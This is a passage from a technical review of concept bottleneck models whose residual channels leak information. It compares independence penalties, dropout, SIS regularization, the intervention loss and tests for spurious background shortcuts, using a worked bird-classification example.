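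| Residual stores | True concepts | Random concepts | Random residual | SIS | CCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 75% | 75% | 75% | 100% | 1 |
| M (bill) | 100% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0.50 |
| S (forest) | 97.5% | 73.75% | 75% | 75% | 0.56 |
| the answer | 100% | 100% | 62.5% | 75% | 0 |

SIS does not distinguish a model that combines the wings with the bill from one that ignores the wings. Only a quarter of the birds belong to the species, so a model that always answers "no" in bottleneck mode agrees with most predictions in default mode. For MNIST-Addition, where each sum is also rare, Debot and Marra use a stricter version that requires all outputs to agree. In the bird example, random concepts distinguish the two models, because the one that ignores the wings stays at 100%.

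An auditor could not use any of the measures to tell the bill from the forest. CTL is zero for both because the concept is hard and accurate. The surplus is 25 points for the bill and 22.5 for the forest.

With random concepts, the two models' accuracies differ by 1.25 points. The true label is "yes" for 25% of the birds, and the forest model also predicts "yes" for 25% after the swap. The label and the prediction are both "yes" for ½ · ½ · ½ · 95% = 11.875% of the birds, so the forest model's accuracy is 100% − 25% − 25% + 2 · 11.875% = 73.75%. For the bill model, the overlap is 12.5%, so its accuracy is 75%.

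Even this small difference does not show that the residual stores the forest. If the residual instead stored a reading of the bill that was wrong for a random 5% of the photographs, every number in its row would be the same as in the row for the forest. Its surplus accuracy and the information that its channel adds to the wing colour would also be the same.

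## Training the residual channel not to repeat the concepts

On CUB, the model with an unrestricted residual channel kept 75% accuracy when given another bird's concepts, because the channel had mostly re-encoded the information in the named concepts. One remedy is to train the residual features R to be statistically independent of the concepts C, which means I(C;R) = 0. Zabounidis and colleagues reason that the label predictor must then use the named concepts, because the residual features no longer contain a copy of them.

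They compare three ways to train the residual channel not to repeat the concepts, and one small example illustrates all three. Suppose half of the birds have black wings, and a residual feature r matches the wing colour c for 90% of birds. If both are coded as +1 or −1, each has variance 1, their covariance is 0.8, and their mutual information is 0.53 bits.

### Whitening

Whitening is a calculation inside the network that replaces a set of features with weighted mixtures of them. The mixtures have variance 1 and are uncorrelated with one another. Zabounidis and colleagues use a fast version that Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Iterative Normalization*, designed for training image classifiers:

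1. For each batch of images, join the concepts and residual features into one list and subtract each feature's average.
2. Compute the covariance matrix Σ and divide it by the sum of its diagonal entries, which gives Σ_N.
3. Start with the identity matrix P₀ and repeat P_k = ½(3P_{k−1} − P_{k−1}³ Σ_N). This approaches the inverse square root of Σ_N.
4. Undo the scaling from step 2 and multiply the features by the result.

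In the example, two rounds of step 3 reduce the correlation from 0.8 to 0.42, and five rounds to below 0.01. Zabounidis and colleagues recommend few rounds, such as two, because more can make training unstable. Huang and colleagues found that small batches also make the normalisation noisy enough to hinder training.

Uncorrelated features can still be dependent. After full whitening, the residual feature in the example is about 1.49r − 0.75c. It takes four values, each of which identifies the wing colour with certainty, whereas the original feature was right for only 90% of birds. Whitening has therefore removed the correlation but increased the information about the wings in the residual.

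### A covariance penalty

The second method adds a term to the training loss:

L = Σ Cov(cᵢ, rⱼ)²,

summed over pairs of a concept and a residual feature. In the example it is 0.8² = 0.64. Unlike whitening, it does not affect correlations between the named concepts, which are often real (birds with black wings tend to have black backs).

The formula Zabounidis and colleagues print leaves out pairs with i = j. Taken literally, this would let the first residual feature copy the first concept, so a designer should include every pair. The penalty also shrinks if the network makes the residual features smaller, which the label predictor can offset with larger weights. Normalising the penalty, as *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes for the language model Steerling-8B, should prevent this.

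Two yes/no features with zero covariance are independent, but a feature can have zero covariance with each of several others and still depend on them jointly. Suppose two independent concepts are each present in half of the photographs, and r records whether exactly one of them is present. The two concepts determine r completely, yet r is uncorrelated with each of them. Neither whitening nor the covariance penalty would detect this dependence.

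### A bound on mutual information

Mutual information covers dependence of every kind, but it is hard to compute from examples. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *CLUB*, derived an upper bound that a network can minimise:

I(C;R) ≤ E_matched[log p(r|c)] − E_shuffled[log p(r|c)].

The first average pairs each image's residual with its own concepts, and the second pairs it with the concepts of a random image. If the residual is independent of the concepts, the pairing makes no difference and the bound is zero. In the wing example the bound is 1.27 bits, over twice the true mutual information of 0.53 bits. Training has to minimize an upper bound because minimizing a lower bound might not reduce the mutual information at all.

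Nobody knows p(r|c) in a real network, so a second network q estimates it. Training alternates between the two:

1. Train q to predict each image's residual from its concepts.
2. For each image, compare the log-probability that q gives to the image's own residual with the one it gives to another image's residual.
3. Adjust the main network to reduce the average difference.

Cheng and colleagues point out that the result is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound once q replaces p. If q has learned nothing and gives the same prediction whatever the concepts are, the two averages are equal and the penalty is zero, however much the residual repeats them. With a good enough q, this method would detect the "exactly one of two" feature.

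### Results on birds, knees and small photographs

Zabounidis and colleagues tested the three methods on CUB with averaged labels, CUB with the original labels, the OAI knee X-rays and CIFAR-100. They used residual channels of 1 to 64 features and averaged the results over three training runs. They always trained the label predictor on the true concepts.

| Dataset | Method | No change | True concepts | Random concepts | Random residual |
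|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, averaged labels | None | 79% | 93% | 75% | 4% |
| | Covariance penalty | 79% | 94% | 61% | 16% |
| | Whitening | 79% | 96% | 60% | 22% |
| | Mutual information | 76% | 96% | 19% | 44% |
| CIFAR-100 | None | 60% | 72% | 59% | 2% |
| | Covariance penalty | 60% | 73% | 59% | 2% |
| | Whitening | 60% | 68% | 59% | 2% |
| | Mutual information | 60% | 83% | 8% | 11% |

The mutual-information penalty is by far the most effective method. On CUB, whitening and the mutual-information penalty both give 96% accuracy with true concepts. With random concepts, accuracy is still 60% for the whitened model but only 19% for the model trained with the penalty, so the whitened model must still be relying mostly on the residual.

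On CIFAR-100, the two covariance methods changed almost nothing, and whitening made corrections less useful. The mutual-information penalty raised accuracy with true concepts from 72% to 83% without lowering ordinary accuracy. With a random residual, the model trained with this penalty scored 11%, the same as a plain bottleneck model using only its predicted categories. This is roughly the result to expect if the residual had learned which class within a category the photograph shows.

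On CIFAR-100, with no penalty or with the covariance penalty, accuracy with true concepts peaked at around two residual features and then declined as the channel grew. With the mutual-information penalty, it kept rising.

On the knee dataset, the mutual-information penalty made the model behave almost exactly like a plain bottleneck model. It scored 94% with true concepts and 40% with random ones, compared with 96% and 39% for the plain model. But the penalty lowered its ordinary accuracy from 72% to 67%, below the plain model's 69%. On CUB with averaged labels, the penalized model's ordinary accuracy was one point higher than the plain model's, but its accuracy with true concepts was three points lower. There seems to be little reason to use the residual channel in either case. The penalty is worthwhile on CIFAR-100, where the concepts leave out most of what the label depends on.

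### Noisy concept labels

The original CUB labels gave a different result. The mutual-information penalty reduced ordinary accuracy from 76% to 73%, and accuracy with true concepts from 77% to 75%. Accuracy with random concepts fell from 74% to 54%, so the model relied more on its concepts. Zabounidis and colleagues conclude that disentanglement is only harmful here, because it forces the label predictor to use concepts that are often wrong.

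The three-point loss is no larger than on CUB with averaged labels, but in that case the penalty made corrections more useful, which it didn't do here.

A likely reason is that the penalty treats the annotation as the concept. Suppose annotators often get the wing colour wrong. A residual feature that records the real wing colour would help identify the species, but it would also be correlated with the annotation, so the penalty would discourage it. An auditor who sees this pattern should check the labels before increasing the penalty's weight.

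### Limiting what the concept scores contain

Other researchers apply information penalties to the concept scores. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* argues that ordinary training requires each score to contain its concept but allows it to contain other information too. The paper adds a penalty on I(Zⱼ;X|Cⱼ), the information that score j contains about the image beyond concept j. For a yes/no concept, this amounts to penalizing the score's squared distance from 3 when the concept is present and from −3 when it is absent, with some random noise added to the score.

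To measure leakage, the paper leaves some known factors out of the concept set and estimates what share of the uncertainty about them the scores remove, beyond what the concepts explain. The table compares a plain bottleneck model with one trained under the strongest penalty. (MPI3D and Shapes3D are sets of images of simple objects, made by varying a few known factors.)

| Dataset | Leaked, plain | Leaked, penalty | Label accuracy, plain | Label accuracy, penalty |
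|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

The penalty removes all the measured leakage on the artificial images, and label accuracy falls to about what the chosen concepts can support. It removes much less leakage on photographs. On CIFAR-10, it leaves nearly all the leakage in place and lowers accuracy by more than three points. For future work, the paper suggests holding the missing factors in an additional latent variable, which would be a residual channel.

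In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) train the concept layer to predict the concepts and the label while penalising I(X;C), all the information the layer has about the image. They tried two versions of this method on six kinds of concept model. For a jointly trained soft model on CUB, the first version raised species accuracy from 70.8% to 72.7% and reduced the oracle impurity score from 4.7 to 2.0. On aPY, another set of photographs with attribute labels, the second version raised accuracy from 79.7% to 86.0%. Results on AwA2 were mixed, and several models did slightly worse than without the penalty.

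When Galliamov and colleagues removed the most predictive half of the CUB concepts, the impurity score was 16.3 without the penalty and 13.3 with it. The unpenalised model with all its concepts scored 4.7, so completing the concept set lowers this score more than adding the penalty does.

Their explanation for the gains is also in some doubt. They found that the plain models sometimes compressed the image more than the penalised ones, although a penalty on I(X;C) should have the opposite effect. They suggest that plain models discard useful information along with the rest. But varying the weight of the penalty gave inconclusive results, so another change to the training may be responsible for part of the improvement.

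Neither approach ensures that a concept score comes from the right part of the photograph. In the bird example, a "hooked bill" score that depends on the forest contains 0.29 bit of information about the photograph beyond the concept, while a score that comes from the bill but is wrong 10% of the time contains 0.47 bit. A penalty on I(Zⱼ;X|Cⱼ) would therefore favour the score that depends on the forest.

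### Shortcuts that satisfy the penalties

In the bird example, the bill and the forest are both independent of wing colour, so none of the three methods discourages the residual from storing either one. The label loss and simplicity bias determine which it stores.

A penalty could even favour the shortcut if the missing cause is correlated with a named concept and the spurious cue is not. Suppose 80% of black-winged birds have hooked bills, but only 20% of other birds do. Among black-winged birds, the forest still matches the bill 95% of the time. Forests are also common behind the other birds, so 77% of birds of either wing colour appear in front of one.

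| Residual stores | Uncertainty left about the label | Information shared with wing colour |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.36 bit | 0 |
| the bill | 0 | 0.28 bit |
| the forest | 0.12 bit | 0 |

If training minimises the first column plus w times the second, storing the forest gives a lower total than storing the bill whenever w is above about 0.41. A network could in principle avoid the penalty by storing the bill only for black-winged birds and something unrelated for the rest, but that feature is more complicated to learn than the forest.

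The penalties can help when the cue is correlated with a named concept, so their protection depends on which concepts are named. For example, if the concept set includes webbed feet, and webbed feet nearly always appear with open water, a residual that stores the water repeats much of the information in the webbed-feet concept, and the penalty discourages this.

### Whether independence is the right aim

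Debot and Marra argue that independence is neither sufficient nor necessary for predictions to rest on named concepts. Information unrelated to the concepts, such as the forest, can still pass through an independent residual channel. And if the label predictor ignores the channel, its contents do not matter, so they need not be independent of the concepts.

They also argue that requiring the residual channel to be independent of the concepts can ruin a good model. Their example is a concept memory reasoner with a complete concept set, where the residual channel is the choice of a logic rule. Suppose, for instance, that the label is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present, and the model has a rule for each way this can happen. Applying both rules to the concepts always gives the right answer. So does picking the appropriate rule for each image, but that requires knowing the concepts.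 If the choice had to be independent of them, the model would pick the wrong rule for half of the "yes" cases, and its accuracy would fall to 75% if all four combinations of concepts were equally common.

This objection is convincing for label predictors that need the channel to combine concepts, but less so for flexible ones. If the concept set is complete, R adds no information about the label once C is known. If R is also independent of C, it contains no information about the label, so no shortcut can pass through it. Exact independence is therefore sufficient when the concept set is complete, but in that case a flexible label predictor does not need a residual channel.

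Ordinary training does not seem to produce models that ignore their residual channel, although such models are possible. Debot and Marra found that models relied on their channels on MNIST-Addition even when they did not need to. However, Espinosa Zarlenga found that with all 112 CUB concepts, every leaky model tested still improved when someone corrected its concepts, including several that had stopped responding to corrections when concepts were missing. One concept embedding model improved only minimally.

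Marcou and colleagues, whose model updates correlated residual features after a correction, want residuals that depend statistically on the concepts without duplicating them. This makes sense when the missing cause is correlated with a named one. If hooked bills are more common on black-winged birds, learning that a bird has black wings should make a hooked bill more likely. When R is independent of C, leaving the residual unchanged after a correction is justified.

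That justification assumes that the label predictor learned from the true concepts. Suppose it learned from predicted concepts, and the residual stores a flag that is 1 when the predicted wing colour is wrong. If errors are equally common for both wing colours, the flag is independent of the true wing colour. The label predictor can learn to reverse the predicted colour whenever the flag is 1, which gives it the right colour every time. But when a person corrects a wrong prediction, the flag stays at 1, so the label predictor reverses the corrected value and uses the wrong colour.

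Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, prove a related result for localisation, a condition that Espinosa Zarlenga proposed. Localisation requires each concept's score to keep the label information that only that concept supplies, even when the residual is known, but it doesn't require independence. For any rate of concept errors below one half, they construct a case where localisation holds exactly, yet correcting the concept while holding the residual fixed increases the average error by as much as they like. Training the label predictor on true concepts, as Zabounidis and colleagues do, removes the incentive to learn an error flag, because the predictor never receives a wrong concept during training.

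## Training the prediction to depend on the concepts

Independence penalties restrict what the residual channel contains. A designer can instead train the label predictor f to use the named concepts properly. Most such methods make f rely less on the residual, but the intervention loss trains f to give the right label when the concepts are right, without limiting its use of the residual.

### Dropping the residual at random

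Kalampalikis and colleagues switch off the whole residual channel with probability p during training. Whenever the channel is off, f has to predict the label from the concepts, so it can't learn to ignore them. They try several values of p and keep those that give a concept channel importance (CCI) above 0.5.

They tested this on the clothing pictures, using eight broad categories as concepts. Their model reached 92.4% accuracy with a residual channel and 57.1% without one. Raising p increased the concepts' share of the credit, and models trained with almost no dropout fell below the 0.5 threshold. Models with complete concept sets needed less dropout. Correcting concepts also helped more in models with a higher CCI on a version of the task with a complete set of eleven concepts.

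More dropout slightly reduced accuracy when the concepts were complete. When they were incomplete, accuracy stayed at the level of an ordinary network even with p close to 1, which suggests that f was still using the channel heavily whenever it was on. The training loss allows this:

(1 − p) · (label loss with the residual) + p · (label loss without it).

This sum doesn't compare the two predictions, so a flexible f can minimise both parts at once. In the bird example, it would give black-winged birds a 50% probability when the channel is off and base its prediction on the forest when the channel is on. The sidechannel independence score (SIS), the share of labels that stay the same in bottleneck mode, would remain at 75% for any p between 0 and 1. A linear f is more constrained because it uses the same concept weights whether the channel is on or off. Dropout then keeps it from using the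 residual to predict what the concepts can predict, which may be why CCI rose.

Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, drop smaller pieces of the residual. Their model, MixCEM, gives each concept a fixed vector for "present" and another for "absent", which are the same for every image. It then adds a residual vector r that depends on the image:

vᵢ⁺ = aᵢ⁺ + (1 − H(p̂ᵢ)) · rᵢ⁺(x),

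where aᵢ⁺ is the fixed vector for "present" and H(p̂ᵢ) is the entropy of the predicted concept, in bits. The less certain the model is about a concept, the less of the residual it adds. Training sets randomly chosen residual vectors to zero, and an extra loss term penalises label errors made from the fixed vectors and the true concepts alone.

The aim is to handle damaged images. If a photograph is noisy, the residual computed from it is unreliable, and that residual stays in the model even after a person corrects every concept. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning. With noise in 5% of the pixels, MixCEM identified 29.7% of the birds in CUB-Incomplete before any corrections, compared with 24.1% for a concept embedding model. On clean photographs the two were about equal, at 74.5% and 74.4%.

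Scaling the residual by certainty does little to stop the model from using the forest background as a shortcut. In a sharp photograph of a black wing, the model predicts the wing colour with high certainty, so the entropy is near zero and nearly all of the residual gets through, including any information about the background.

### Fitting the concepts first

Another approach changes the order of training. Yuksekgonul and colleagues fit the label predictor to the concepts, freeze it, and then fit the residual. Shang and colleagues alternate between fitting the predictor and fitting the residual in every batch of images.

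The order of training matters when the residual could repeat a concept. Suppose one residual feature detects wing colour, which is also a named concept. If the concept part and the residual are trained together, f may put its weight on the named concept, on the unnamed copy, or on both. If the concept part is trained first and already gives the right probability for each wing colour, adding the copy, or any other function of wing colour, to the score can't lower the loss.

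Adding the residual also leaves the concept weights unchanged, so a user can read them as before. Yuksekgonul and colleagues caution that the net effect of the concepts may still differ, because the residual contributes to the score.

That amount has no upper limit, so it can still decide the answer. The protection against copying also weakens when some concept predictions are wrong, because a second reading of the wings can then correct some of the errors. Debot and Marra built a model similar to Shang and colleagues' and found that it raised SIS only slightly on CelebA.

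### Penalising disagreement with bottleneck mode

Debot and Marra penalise reliance on the residual directly. SIS itself is unsuitable as a training loss because it counts matching labels, and a small change to the weights usually leaves that count unchanged. They compare probabilities instead and train the model to maximise

log p(y|c,x) + α · log p(c|x) − β · D(default mode, bottleneck mode),

summed over the training images. The first two terms reward correct labels and correct concepts. D measures how far apart the label probabilities are in the two modes, and β sets the strength of the penalty. They call this SIS regularization.

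In bottleneck mode, the model replaces the residual with a value it learned during training. If the residual is a vector, this value is a single vector used for every image. Learning it takes less computation than averaging over the training set.

The bird example shows what the penalty removes. Let D be the total variation distance, which for a yes/no label is the difference between the two probabilities of "yes". Measure the label loss in bits, and suppose the residual feature agrees with the bill in a share a of the photographs. With a flexible f, the best model stops using the feature once

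β ≥ 2(2a − 1) / ln 2.

The threshold is about 2.89 for a perfect reading of the bill and about 2.60 for the forest, with a = 0.95. A β between these values rules out the forest and keeps the bill. But if the network reads the bill correctly in only 90% of photographs, the bill's threshold falls to 2.31. A β of 2.5 then rules out the bill and keeps the forest, because the penalty removes the less predictive feature first, whether or not it is spurious.

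A moderate penalty may also lower the model's confidence without changing its answers. At β = 2, the model that uses the bill gives the right answer a probability of 72% instead of 100% for black-winged birds. Every predicted label stays the same, and so does SIS. A designer therefore can't infer SIS from a low penalty and needs to measure it again after training.

Debot and Marra trained five kinds of model on CelebA and MNIST-Addition with many values of β. On CelebA, the models predicted whether a face was male, young or attractive, using the remaining attributes as concepts. Those attributes do not fully determine the labels.

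Models trained only for accuracy had low SIS on both datasets. The penalty raised SIS substantially, and on CelebA designers could choose how much accuracy to give up for a higher SIS. On MNIST-Addition, models with a neural network as label predictor could stop using the channel and stay accurate, unlike those with a linear predictor. Stronger penalties also made concept corrections more effective.

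On CelebA, the penalty raised SIS more than random dropout did. Dropout helped only as long as accuracy did not fall, which is consistent with its loss never comparing the two modes.

The clearest example is a linear model on CelebA. The most accurate version reached 84.94% when trained without the penalty and 84.75% when trained with it. Debot and Marra also compared the weights for predicting "young". Many of the ten largest belonged to unnamed features without the penalty, whereas the large weights belonged to named concepts such as "gray hair" with it, and the concepts' share of the total weight was much larger.

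A loss of 0.19 points is small enough to accept for a readable model. The weights are weaker evidence than SIS, though, because an unnamed feature with a small weight can still have a strong effect if its values are large. SIS depends on the model's outputs, so rescaling a feature doesn't affect it.

A high SIS also limits the damage a shortcut can do. If turning off the channel changes 5% of the labels, the accuracy of the two modes can differ by at most five percentage points. This holds for images like those in the test set. On unfamiliar images, the channel may produce different values and change more labels, so anyone moving the model to a new hospital should measure SIS again there. Running the model permanently in bottleneck mode removes the risk from the channel but limits accuracy to what the concepts allow.

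### Penalising errors made with the true concepts

Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss that measures how well the model predicts the label after someone has corrected every concept:

L_int = average of −log p(y | true concepts, residual from the image).

Training adds λ_int times this intervention loss to the usual label and concept losses. The extra term requires one more pass through the label predictor f, and it lengthened training by about 10% for a concept embedding model. Independent training is the extreme case, in which f learns only from true concepts. Concept embedding models train on something close to this loss because they also receive some true concept values during training.

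The intervention loss also discourages f from relying on an error flag, a residual feature that marks photographs in which the predicted wing colour is wrong. It trains f on the flagged photographs with the colour corrected, so reversing the colour gives the wrong label. If the concepts are hard and wing colour determines the label, the best compromise for these photographs is to assign probability λ_int / (1 + λ_int) to the label that the colour indicates, which is 83% when λ_int = 5.

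The effect on the residual is the opposite of SIS regularization. Espinosa Zarlenga proves that minimising the intervention loss maximises the information the residual adds to the concepts. The proof is short:

1. As with the ordinary label loss, the lowest possible loss for a given residual R is H(Y|C,R), provided that f is flexible enough to learn the correct probabilities.
2. H(Y|C,R) = H(Y|C) − I(Y;R|C).
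3. H(Y|C) depends only on the data, so training can lower the loss only by raising I(Y;R|C).

In the bird example, the predicted wing colour is always correct, so the intervention loss equals the ordinary label loss. Adding it therefore does no more to make the model rely on the bill than the label loss does alone.

### The case for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga does not regard the extra information as a defect. When the concept set is incomplete, an accurate model has to get some information from outside it, so the useful question is whether that information interferes with the concepts. Leakage is benign if it meets two conditions:

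- **Sufficiency:** I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C). The residual supplies all the label information that the concepts lack.
- **Localization:** I(Y;C̄ᵢ|Rᵢ,Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y;Cᵢ|C₋ᵢ). Here C̄ᵢ is the part of concept i's representation that a correction changes, Rᵢ is the rest of it, and −i means all the other concepts. What concept i tells us about the label should be in the part that a person can edit.

The table works out both quantities for the bird example, where wing colour is the only concept.

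| Residual stores | Sufficiency: I(Y;R∣C), target 0.5 bit | Localization: I(Y;C∣R), target 0.31 bit |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0.31 |
| a copy of the wing colour | 0 | 0 |
| the answer, C AND M | 0.5 | 0 |
| the bill | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| the forest | 0.36 | 0.44 |

Localization correctly rules out the copy and the stored answer, because editing the wing colour would add nothing in either case. Read strictly as near-equality, it would also count against the bill, because wing colour is more informative about the species once the bill is known. It is more sensible to read the condition as "at least as large". The bill then meets both conditions, and the forest fails only because it sometimes conflicts with the bill.

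Minimising the intervention loss gives sufficiency but does not directly enforce localization. Espinosa Zarlenga expects localization to follow from simplicity bias. During training, f repeatedly receives the true concepts in a fixed place, and it is simpler to read them there and use the residual for whatever is missing than to learn to store a second copy of each concept elsewhere.

This is plausible, and an experiment supports it. Espinosa Zarlenga took an ordinary network with no concept loss, picked one neuron for each of the 22 concepts in CUB-Incomplete, and set those neurons to the true concept values when computing the intervention loss. The neurons began to track their concepts. On average, a neuron scored a bird with its concept higher than a bird without it in 80.8% of pairs, where chance is 50%. Correcting the neurons also improved the network's accuracy.

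But the same bias that leads f to read the wing colour from its labelled neuron can also lead the residual to encode the forest instead of the bill.

The main demonstration uses a hybrid model with 22 named concepts and 500 unlabelled neurons. The table compares the version trained at λ_int = 5 to an independently trained model that has almost no leakage.

| | Hybrid with intervention loss | Independent model |
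|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 73.3% | 47.6% |
| Concept score (chance is 50%) | 93.7% | 93.9% |
| Inputs to the label predictor | 522 | 22 |

The hybrid was far more accurate from the start, and correcting concepts improved it further. After several corrections, it was more accurate than the independent model with all its concepts corrected.

Both models have linear label predictors, so Espinosa Zarlenga could compare how they use the concepts. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five inputs with the largest weights in each model and counted how many the two lists shared. On average, the hybrid shared 4.31 of its top five with the independent model. Two independent models trained from different random starts shared 4.45, and a hybrid trained without the intervention loss shared only 2.01 with the independent model. Lists of other lengths gave similar results.

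This is good evidence that the hybrid uses the named concepts much as the independent model does. The 500 neurons could still have a large influence on the result, through many small weights or through small weights on large values, and they presumably account for most of the 26 points of extra accuracy.

The effect on corrections also appeared on other data, including all 312 noisy CUB attributes and CIFAR-10 concepts labelled by a vision-language model. Models that store their extra information in the concept scores were one exception. On AwA2-Incomplete, jointly trained soft models became more accurate than independent ones when trained with the intervention loss, but lost accuracy as corrections overwrote the scores. On SUN, a scene dataset with 717 classes and only about 20 images per class, Espinosa Zarlenga also dropped 75% of the residual neurons during training to stop them from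 memorising the images.

### Whether users can still follow the reasoning

The main objection, raised by both Havasi and colleagues and Parisini and colleagues, is that a user who looks at the concepts can no longer work out how the model reached its answer. Debot and Marra build this objection into their terminology by calling a prediction "representation interpretable" only if it comes entirely from units that people can understand. They point out that a model can respond to corrections and still rely on unnamed features, and such a model fails their standard however responsive it is.

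Espinosa Zarlenga gives three replies. First, an incomplete concept set can't fully explain any model's predictions, whether or not the model leaks. Second, partial explanations are still useful, and human experts often give them. Third, critics rarely define interpretability precisely enough to test whether leakage reduces it. On the measures they do use, such as concept accuracy and the effect of corrections, the hybrid does about as well as the independent model or better.

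The first reply seems mistaken. The independent model lacks some of the concepts needed to explain why a bird belongs to its species. But its prediction can still be fully explained, because anyone with the 22 scores and the weights can recompute it, whether or not it is right. Recomputing the hybrid's prediction also requires 500 unnamed numbers.

SIS also meets the demand for a testable definition. The accuracy of a model's two modes can't differ by more than the share of labels on which they disagree. If the hybrid in bottleneck mode were no more accurate than the independent model, turning off its channel would change at least 25.7% of its labels. Its SIS would then be at most about 74%, and the concepts would not account for the answer for at least a quarter of the birds.

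The argument from usefulness is stronger. Few people would use a classifier that is wrong more than half the time just because they can follow its reasoning, and a hybrid that accepts corrections offers them more than an ordinary network does. This argument is weakest when a user checks the concepts to see whether the model relied on something it shouldn't have, because the unnamed features are where that is most likely to happen.

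The intervention loss doesn't ensure that partial corrections help, because it covers only the case in which every concept is correct. A busy radiologist might correct only one or two. Verghese and colleagues showed that correcting a concept can increase the error even when localization holds exactly.

### Corrections that also update the residual

In a hybrid model, correcting a concept does not change the residual. Suppose glare made the model mistake dark wings for pale ones and also distorted an unlabelled residual feature that describes the bill. Correcting the wing colour would leave that feature distorted.

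Marcou and colleagues designed Res-SCBM to pass the correction on. It extends the stochastic concept bottleneck model (SCBM), which treats the concept scores as draws from one joint Gaussian distribution, so that correcting one concept shifts the others. Res-SCBM adds the residual features to the same distribution. For each image, the network predicts a mean μ for every score and a covariance matrix Σ that describes how the scores vary together. When a person corrects all the concepts, the mean of the residual scores becomes

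μ_r + Σ_rc Σ_cc⁻¹ (z_c − μ_c),

where z_c holds the corrected concept scores. The model then converts the scores to probabilities and draws a 0 or 1 for each feature.

For example, suppose a model has one concept, black wings, and one residual feature. The wing score has mean −1 and variance 1, the residual score also has mean −1, and their covariance is 0.5. If a person marks the wings as black and this sets the wing score to 3, the wing score rises by 4, so the residual score's mean rises by 0.5 · 4 = 2, from −1 to 1. At the mean, the probability that the residual feature is on rises from 27% to 73%.

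The covariance describes how the scores vary together for a single image. Black wings and hooked bills may often occur together in the dataset, but the network's predicted means can capture that entirely. The covariance is then close to zero, so a correction barely changes the residual. Marcou and colleagues list this as a limitation.

Training uses a version of the intervention loss in which the residual updates before f predicts the label. The table gives accuracy with 20 residual features, before any corrections.

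| Model | CUB-Incomplete | AwA2-Incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| SCBM, no residual | 49.0% | 68.4% |
| Concept embedding model | 64.8% | 91.9% |
| Res-SCBM without the intervention loss | 64.4% | 91.9% |
| Res-SCBM | 68.2% | 91.8% |

The residual accounts for most of the gain over SCBM. On CUB-Incomplete, the intervention loss adds nearly four points before anyone corrects a concept. With the complete concept sets, Res-SCBM is less than one point better than SCBM.

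The intervention loss also kept corrections effective when Marcou and colleagues increased the residual from 20 features to 500 as a stress test. With the loss, accuracy rose with corrections about as steeply as it did with 20 features. The concept predictions were similarly good in all versions, so the difference must come from how f used them.

These results show the value of the intervention loss more clearly than the value of the Gaussian. In the stress test, every version of Res-SCBM updated its residual after a correction, but the version trained without the loss still failed with 500 features. Espinosa Zarlenga's hybrid, which also had 500 unlabelled neurons, used the loss without a Gaussian and responded well to corrections. The updates may still help when someone corrects only a few concepts. In that setting, Res-SCBM was more accurate than the concept embedding model on CUB-Incomplete,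 but the two models also differ in other ways.

### Corrections and the forest

A model can respond to every correction as it should and still depend on a shortcut. Suppose the bird model gets the wing colour wrong for a random 10% of photographs, and f was trained on the true concepts. The table gives accuracy before and after a person corrects the wing colour.

| Residual stores | Background matches bill in | Before correction | After correction |
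|---|---|---|---|
| the bill | any share | 95% | 100% |
| the forest | 95% | 92.75% | 97.5% |
| the forest | 50% | 72.5% | 75% |
| the forest | 5% | 52.25% | 52.5% |

On photographs from the same source as the training data, concept corrections add 5 points to the model that uses the bill and 4.75 to the one that uses the forest, so a designer who looked only at those gains would approve both. The forest model uses the wing colour correctly, but its remaining errors come from the background, which no concept correction changes.

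An experiment with real photographs supports the same conclusion. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared MixCEM with IntCEM, a concept embedding model whose training loss rewards good responses to corrections. They used an incomplete concept set and the images in which Koh and colleagues had pasted birds onto new backgrounds. When the backgrounds no longer matched the species, MixCEM's accuracy was more than ten points higher than IntCEM's, even after both models had received the true value of every concept.

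## Testing whether the leaked information is a shortcut

The measures described so far give similar scores to a residual channel that stores the shape of a bird's bill and one that stores the forest behind the bird, because both features predict the species in the training photographs. The two channels lead to different predictions only for birds whose background doesn't match their bill. To tell the channels apart, an auditor has to suspect that the model relies on the forest, then test it on photographs in which forest backgrounds are no longer correlated with the species.

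### A test in five steps

1. List the cues the model might be using.
2. Build a test set in which a suspected cue is unrelated to the label, with enough images of every combination of label and cue.
3. Run the model on this set in normal mode and in bottleneck mode, where the residual features take a value that does not depend on the image.
4. Report accuracy separately for each combination, including the one where it is lowest (the worst-off group).
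5. Check whether a simple classifier can read the cue from the residual features, and whether changing the cue in an image changes the label.

The table applies steps 3 and 4 to the black-winged birds from the earlier example, which belong to the species if they have a hooked bill. The last column describes a channel that encodes the bill incorrectly in a random 5% of photographs. On ordinary test data, none of the measures could distinguish this channel from one that encodes the forest.

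| Black-winged birds | Bottleneck mode | Residual stores the forest | Residual misreads 5% of bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hooked bill, forest | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| Hooked bill, water | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Straight bill, forest | 100% | 0% | 95% |
| Straight bill, water | 100% | 100% | 95% |

If the four groups are the same size, the forest model is right half the time in either mode, so average accuracy does not show the channel's effect. In normal mode, the forest model recognises every hooked-billed bird in a forest and none over water. In bottleneck mode, the background has no effect, so the cue must reach the label through the residual channel. If the gap between backgrounds remained in bottleneck mode, the named concepts would be carrying the cue. Comparing probabilities as well as labels is useful because a cue can affect the concept scores even when the model answers "no" for every bird.

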